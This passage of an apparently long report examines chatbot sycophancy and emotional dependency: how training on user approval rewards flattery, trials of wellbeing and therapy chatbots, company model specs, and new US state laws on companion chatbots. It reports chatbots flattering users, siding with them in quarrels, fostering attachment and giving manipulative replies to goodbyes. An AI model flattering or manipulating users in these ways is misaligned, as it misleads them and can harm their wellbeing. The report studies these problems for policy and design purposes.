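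| Approval data increase flattery | Shapira and colleagues' experiments, and OpenAI's account of GPT-4o | Tested on factual questions; likely but unproven in a released product |

None of these studies follows the whole loop through several rounds. Cheng and colleagues come closest to connecting two of its steps. People who discussed their own conflicts rated the flattering chatbot's replies about 9% higher in quality and were more likely to say they would use it again. A company would collect high ratings and repeat visits as signs of approval, but the researchers didn't check whether the people who said they would return actually did.

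Training on approval also gives more weight to the people who use the chatbot most. In a hypothetical example, 10 heavy users each send 50 messages a day and 90 light users each send two. The heavy users are a tenth of the customers but write 500 of the 680 messages, so about 74% of the reactions could come from them. People who leave because they find the flattery off-putting stop supplying data. If the heaviest users are also the most emotionally dependent, the next version will produce more of what those users already approve of.

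Training on user approval probably wouldn't increase flattery without limit. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants enjoyed an extra-flattering chatbot slightly less than an ordinary one, and in Kirk and colleagues' trial the warmest setting was less popular than a milder one. Training should stop adding flattery when more of it would lower approval. That point depends on what users enjoy, so it could still be well beyond what is good for them.

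### Do companies have a reason to stop?

Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because it encourages people to adopt a chatbot and keep using it. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), which examines people who rely on chatbots for mental health support, calls attachment a predictable consequence of systems built for warmth and continued engagement. On this view, whether a company meant its chatbot to flatter matters much less than whether it could have foreseen the result and put users' safety ahead of the extra use.

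Training on approval can also hurt companies, because advice that nobody trusts is hard to sell. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, although early users had liked it. But this pressure only discourages flattery that people notice, and Cheng and colleagues' participants were about as likely to call the flattering chatbot objective as the critical one. Someone whose sister has stopped speaking to them may well blame the sister and give the chatbot another positive rating for agreeing.

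Approval often reflects real help. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Han and colleagues found that predicted hearts and helpfulness tended to rise and fall together, and that people gave hearts to factual answers they thought were correct. On most of Shapira and colleagues' questions, the reward favoured correcting the user. A company that ignored approval would lose much of its information about which replies are confusing, rude or useless. Training on approval causes trouble mainly when users can't judge a reply as they read it, which is common with personal advice.

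Companies also train on much more than user approval, including ratings from paid raters, written rules, judgments from other AI models and, for tasks such as programming, automatic checks of whether the answer works. Paid raters and AI judges can be fooled too, as Williams and colleagues point out, but a chatbot usually knows nothing about the individual rater and so can't tailor its flattery to them. Newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 are less sycophantic than the ones they replaced, which suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy, though the comparisons don't show which change in training was responsible. Automatic checks are the least susceptible to flattery, but they can't assess personal advice, such as whether someone should have gone to their sister's birthday dinner.

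Longer-term signals, such as the satisfaction ratings that OpenAI said it would emphasise, should reflect some effects that a thumbs-up misses. A user who liked being told they were right in a quarrel with their sister may think less of that answer after a month without hearing from her. Retention is a more doubtful substitute, because people return both to things that help them and to things they depend on. If a chatbot encourages a lonely user to make friends, and the user does so and stops opening the app, the company will count them as a lost customer.

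## Which changes to design, policy or law keep the benefits and reduce the harm?

Designing chatbots to flatter users less and do less to form a bond with them probably preserves most of their benefit. Apps that encourage people to spend time with others also look promising. Researchers have tested both approaches in randomised trials, though the effects were small or the comparisons weak. There is very little evidence on whether break prompts, age limits or the new laws help anyone.

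### Apps built to improve wellbeing

Flourish is a wellbeing app for students. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks how the user feels, talks it over briefly and suggests an activity, such as taking a nature walk or paying someone a compliment. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges either to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to join a waiting list.

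By the sixth week, app users reported more positive mood than the waiting-list group, by 0.33 standard deviations. Their sense of belonging and resilience had also grown more, and their loneliness had fallen faster. Mindfulness declined in the waiting-list group but held steady among app users. The researchers found no clear effect on negative mood, depression, anxiety or stress.

These results are encouraging for an app that people used for only 5 to 20 minutes a week. But most were only just statistically significant, and the team tested about a dozen outcomes. Chance could account for one or two of the six main positive results, but is unlikely to explain all six. Two of the researchers work for the company behind Flourish, and a third, De Freitas, holds shares in it. The colleagues who recruited the students and collected the data declared no conflicts of interest.

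The waiting list shows how similar students fared over the same weeks. Loneliness fell in both groups as the term went on, so without the comparison the researchers might have attributed the whole drop to the app. But students on a waiting list know they have received nothing, while app users may report feeling better because they expect to or because they enjoy the attention.

The comparison also can't show whether students needed the chatbot, since a printed list of the same activities might have worked as well. In the UBC trial, the chatbot Sam did no more for loneliness than a one-sentence journal, but it might have looked effective if it had been compared with a waiting list.

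Cachia and colleagues suspect that loneliness fell partly because Sunnie encouraged students to do things with other people. Researchers could test this by giving some students Sunnie without the activities and giving other students only the activities.

### Therapy chatbots

The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot also used a waiting list. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau recruited 210 adults who had depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Some received Therabot, which was developed at Dartmouth College and trained on examples of evidence-based therapy. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), Therabot users' depression symptoms fell by an average of 51%, their anxiety symptoms by 31% and their eating disorder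 concerns by 19%.

Those percentages measure change since the start of the trial, and some of that change would have happened without Therabot. After eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by about 8 points with Therabot and about 4 on the waiting list. The difference between the groups is still large, at over 0.8 standard deviations. But Heinz warns in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health".

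A chatbot built for therapy may not be much better than a general one. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to use a therapy chatbot, use ChatGPT or only complete questionnaires. Depression fell more with either chatbot than with questionnaires alone, and the two chatbots did not differ significantly. Neither had a clear effect on anxiety or wellbeing. But with only about 60 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate advantage for the therapy chatbot.

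These trials suggest that a chatbot can benefit people without acting as their friend. They tested chatbots as treatment or coaching, so they don't show that an open-ended companion would help.

### Changing what training rewards

Developers could ask people a week later whether they were glad of the advice, instead of relying on a thumbs-up. They would get far fewer answers, but they could train a reward model to predict them, much as Chai trained one to predict whether users would keep chatting. They could also ask raters to read the other person's account of a quarrel before judging a reply. If a user has quarrelled with her sister, a rater who has read the sister's account may think less of a reply that says "you were right to put yourself first".

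Neither method guarantees good advice. For example, a user who still blames her sister a week later may be glad the chatbot agreed with her. It is also not known whether a companion trained either way would leave its users better off after a month.

Developers can also penalise sycophancy directly, and Shapira and colleagues propose a way to calculate the size of the penalty. In the earlier example, the flattering reply scored 0.405 higher than the candid one, and tuning raised the share of flattering replies from 50% to 98%. Subtracting 0.405 from each flattering reply's score would cancel that advantage and keep the share at 50%.

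The main difficulty is telling flattery from deserved praise. If the software mistook deserved praise for flattery and applied the same penalty, the odds of that praise would fall by a factor of about 58, and the chatbot might withhold encouragement from people who had earned it. Pulipaka and colleagues found a similar side effect with instructions to be accurate, but not with instructions to be both honest and warm.

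Less flattery may leave users slightly more satisfied with their social lives, as in the three-week trial described earlier. But many people prefer a flattering chatbot, so a company that reduces flattery may lose users to a competitor that doesn't.

Reducing chatbots' relationship-seeking behaviour is the best-tested change. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, people became less attached to the colder chatbots, with no measurable loss of emotional or social health. A milder setting could keep some of the enjoyment while avoiding the most intense bonding.

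But the people in that trial didn't already have a companion chatbot when it began. When Replika's companions suddenly stopped engaging in romance in 2023, many users grieved. A company could give new users a less relationship-seeking chatbot and change existing users' companions gradually. Li and colleagues recommend that companies publish logs of updates that affect safety, so that users know what has changed.

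Chatbots can also encourage users to turn to other people. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to ChatGPT meant partly to do this. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards in the conversations the update targeted. That figure doesn't measure whether more users called a friend or felt less lonely.

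### Break prompts, crisis referrals and age limits

Some laws require a reminder to take a break after three hours of continuous chatting. Very few people would see it, since even the heaviest user in the four-week ChatGPT trial averaged only 28 minutes a day. Someone who talks to a companion for an hour each before work, at lunch and in bed might never see it either. The reminder could still help the few people who chat all night, but researchers would need to test it on them.

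Referring people in crisis to a helpline is easier to justify, because it takes little effort and might save a life. In Hull and colleagues' study of Ash, clinicians confirmed that the chatbot's automated safeguards had worked appropriately, but that doesn't show whether the people referred got help. Researchers could compare giving users a phone number with giving them a button that connects them immediately, and count how many people reach a counsellor in each case.

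Character.AI went further in November 2025 by barring minors from open-ended chat. This should reduce whatever harm its chatbots do to teenagers, as long as its age checks work. But teenagers can move to another app or confide in a general assistant. The change may also have hurt teenagers who were already attached to its chatbots, since losing other companions hurt the users in Do and colleagues' study.

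Companies can also let users choose a chatbot's personality, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT. Someone who wants blunt advice about a quarrel can then ask for it. But the people who most need to hear another point of view may choose the most agreeable personality, so offering a choice protects people only if every option is honest.

### What developers promise and what their models do

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2026 version is organised around five values, including honesty and human agency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Under this version, a model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

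The Spec also warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". The model should consider how users might respond if they had more information or time to think. If someone wants to send an angry email, it can mention that they might regret it, but the user decides. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

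Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has similar aims. Claude should not flatter people or encourage them to use it more than is good for them. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would approve of it on reflection. Claude can give emotional support to someone who seeks it while helping them find other sources of support. The constitution also rules out white lies, and Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

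Both companies' models still fall short of these aims. Anthropic's study of Claude's personal advice found sycophancy in a quarter of conversations about relationships, and those conversations took place after Anthropic published the constitution. In Klem and Peters's tests, both companies' apps often sided with both people in a conflict. OpenAI hadn't yet published the October Spec when ChatGPT was tested, so that result doesn't show how well its models follow it. But OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version.

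*SpecEval* (2025) points out that OpenAI's policy already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering GPT-4o update, so a written policy may not be enough to prevent it. A policy gives outsiders something to test a model against, but they still have to run the tests. Measurements of reliance are especially scarce because researchers have to follow users over time as well as read the model's replies.

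### What the law requires

In the US, most of the new rules come from the states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* lists about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* reports that 11 states had passed such laws by June 2026.

| Law | Who it covers | Main requirements | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's first companion law | All users | Crisis protocol, and regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human | November 2025 |
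| California's SB 243 | All users, with extra rules for known minors | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI, a crisis protocol, and break reminders for minors every three hours | January 2026 |
| New York's second law | Under-18s | Ban on 12 kinds of unsafe feature, and age checks | January 2027 |
| California's SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Mainly under-18s | Age checks, risk assessments, independent audits and protective default settings | Mostly July 2027 |

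The early laws rely heavily on telling users that they are talking to a machine, which probably does little for people who already know. Newer laws also regulate how companies design chatbots. Oregon and Washington passed such laws in March 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

New York's second law, signed in October 2026, bans chatbots from pretending to be human or building emotional dependency when they talk to minors. Companies face civil penalties of up to $25,000 (Xinhua, *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots*, 2026), and a court could also order them to shut down the chatbot (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

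Proving that a chatbot made a particular child dependent is hard, because the child may already have been lonely. Regulators could more easily test the chatbot's replies, for example by saying goodbye many times and counting the manipulative responses, as De Freitas and colleagues did. California's independent auditors could run similar tests on accounts set up as children's.

According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), SB 1119 will require companies either to determine every user's age or to treat everyone as a child. It replaces SB 243's three-hour break reminder for minors with broader protections, including turning off push notifications and long-term memory by default. A California State Senate press release adds that the default settings include time limits, and that only a parent can change them.

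The California laws cover any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, with exceptions such as customer service bots, so they probably apply to some general assistants too. But a company that identifies and excludes minors avoids most of the duties in SB 1119. Some companies may therefore decide it's cheaper to ban teenagers than to build them a safer product.

There is no comparable federal law. A House committee has approved a bill that would require mental health safeguards and breaks after three hours, according to IAPP's *A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate*. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they profit from engagement. The inquiry could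 uncover useful data but doesn't set rules.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to AI, unless that is obvious. It also bans AI that exploits people's age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 would have gone further in some respects, by requiring a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a human to take over if a user talked about suicide.

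None of this yet shows which laws work, and two of the four laws in the table haven't taken effect. Because the laws start on different dates, researchers could compare how teenagers' loneliness changes in states that adopt a rule early and in states that adopt it later.

### Freedom, privacy and isolated users

Adults may reasonably object to a government or company deciding how affectionate their chatbot can be. People are free to watch television all evening, and a companion that someone enjoys may do them no harm. Default settings that adults can change respect their freedom better than bans do. The objection is weaker against rules on deception, because users can't choose freely when a chatbot misleads them.

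Businesses and child-safety groups disagree about how strict the laws should be. According to a California State Assembly analysis of AB 2023, a bill similar to SB 1119, the American Innovators Network argued that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups, while the Children's Advocacy Institute argued that it did too little to protect children.

Age checks also affect adults' privacy. In California, a phone can pass its user's age range to an app, but people who use a browser may need another form of proof. Proposed rules would allow face scans, government ID, or cryptographic methods that reveal only whether someone is a minor. New York requires companies to offer at least one method that doesn't use government ID and to delete the age data afterwards (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Even so, someone who wants to discuss an affair or an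 addiction may be unwilling to prove their age first.

Telling parents about a crisis involves a similar trade-off. A parent who learns that their child is in immediate danger may be able to save the child's life. But a teenager who fears their parents may stop confiding in a chatbot that could alert the family. When there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, California lets companies either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line, so a company can help without involving the family.

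Isolated people could lose the most from a badly designed restriction. If a teenager has nobody else to talk to, banning them from a companion app leaves them with nobody. Even reminders might hurt them, and UW-Milwaukee quotes Laestadius as saying that researchers need to find out when reminders "should be paused". A company that removes a companion could tell users in advance, let them keep their conversations and help them find a local group or counsellor. Researchers should then follow both the people who stay and those who leave, because a company's own figures would show only that the latter had stopped using the app.
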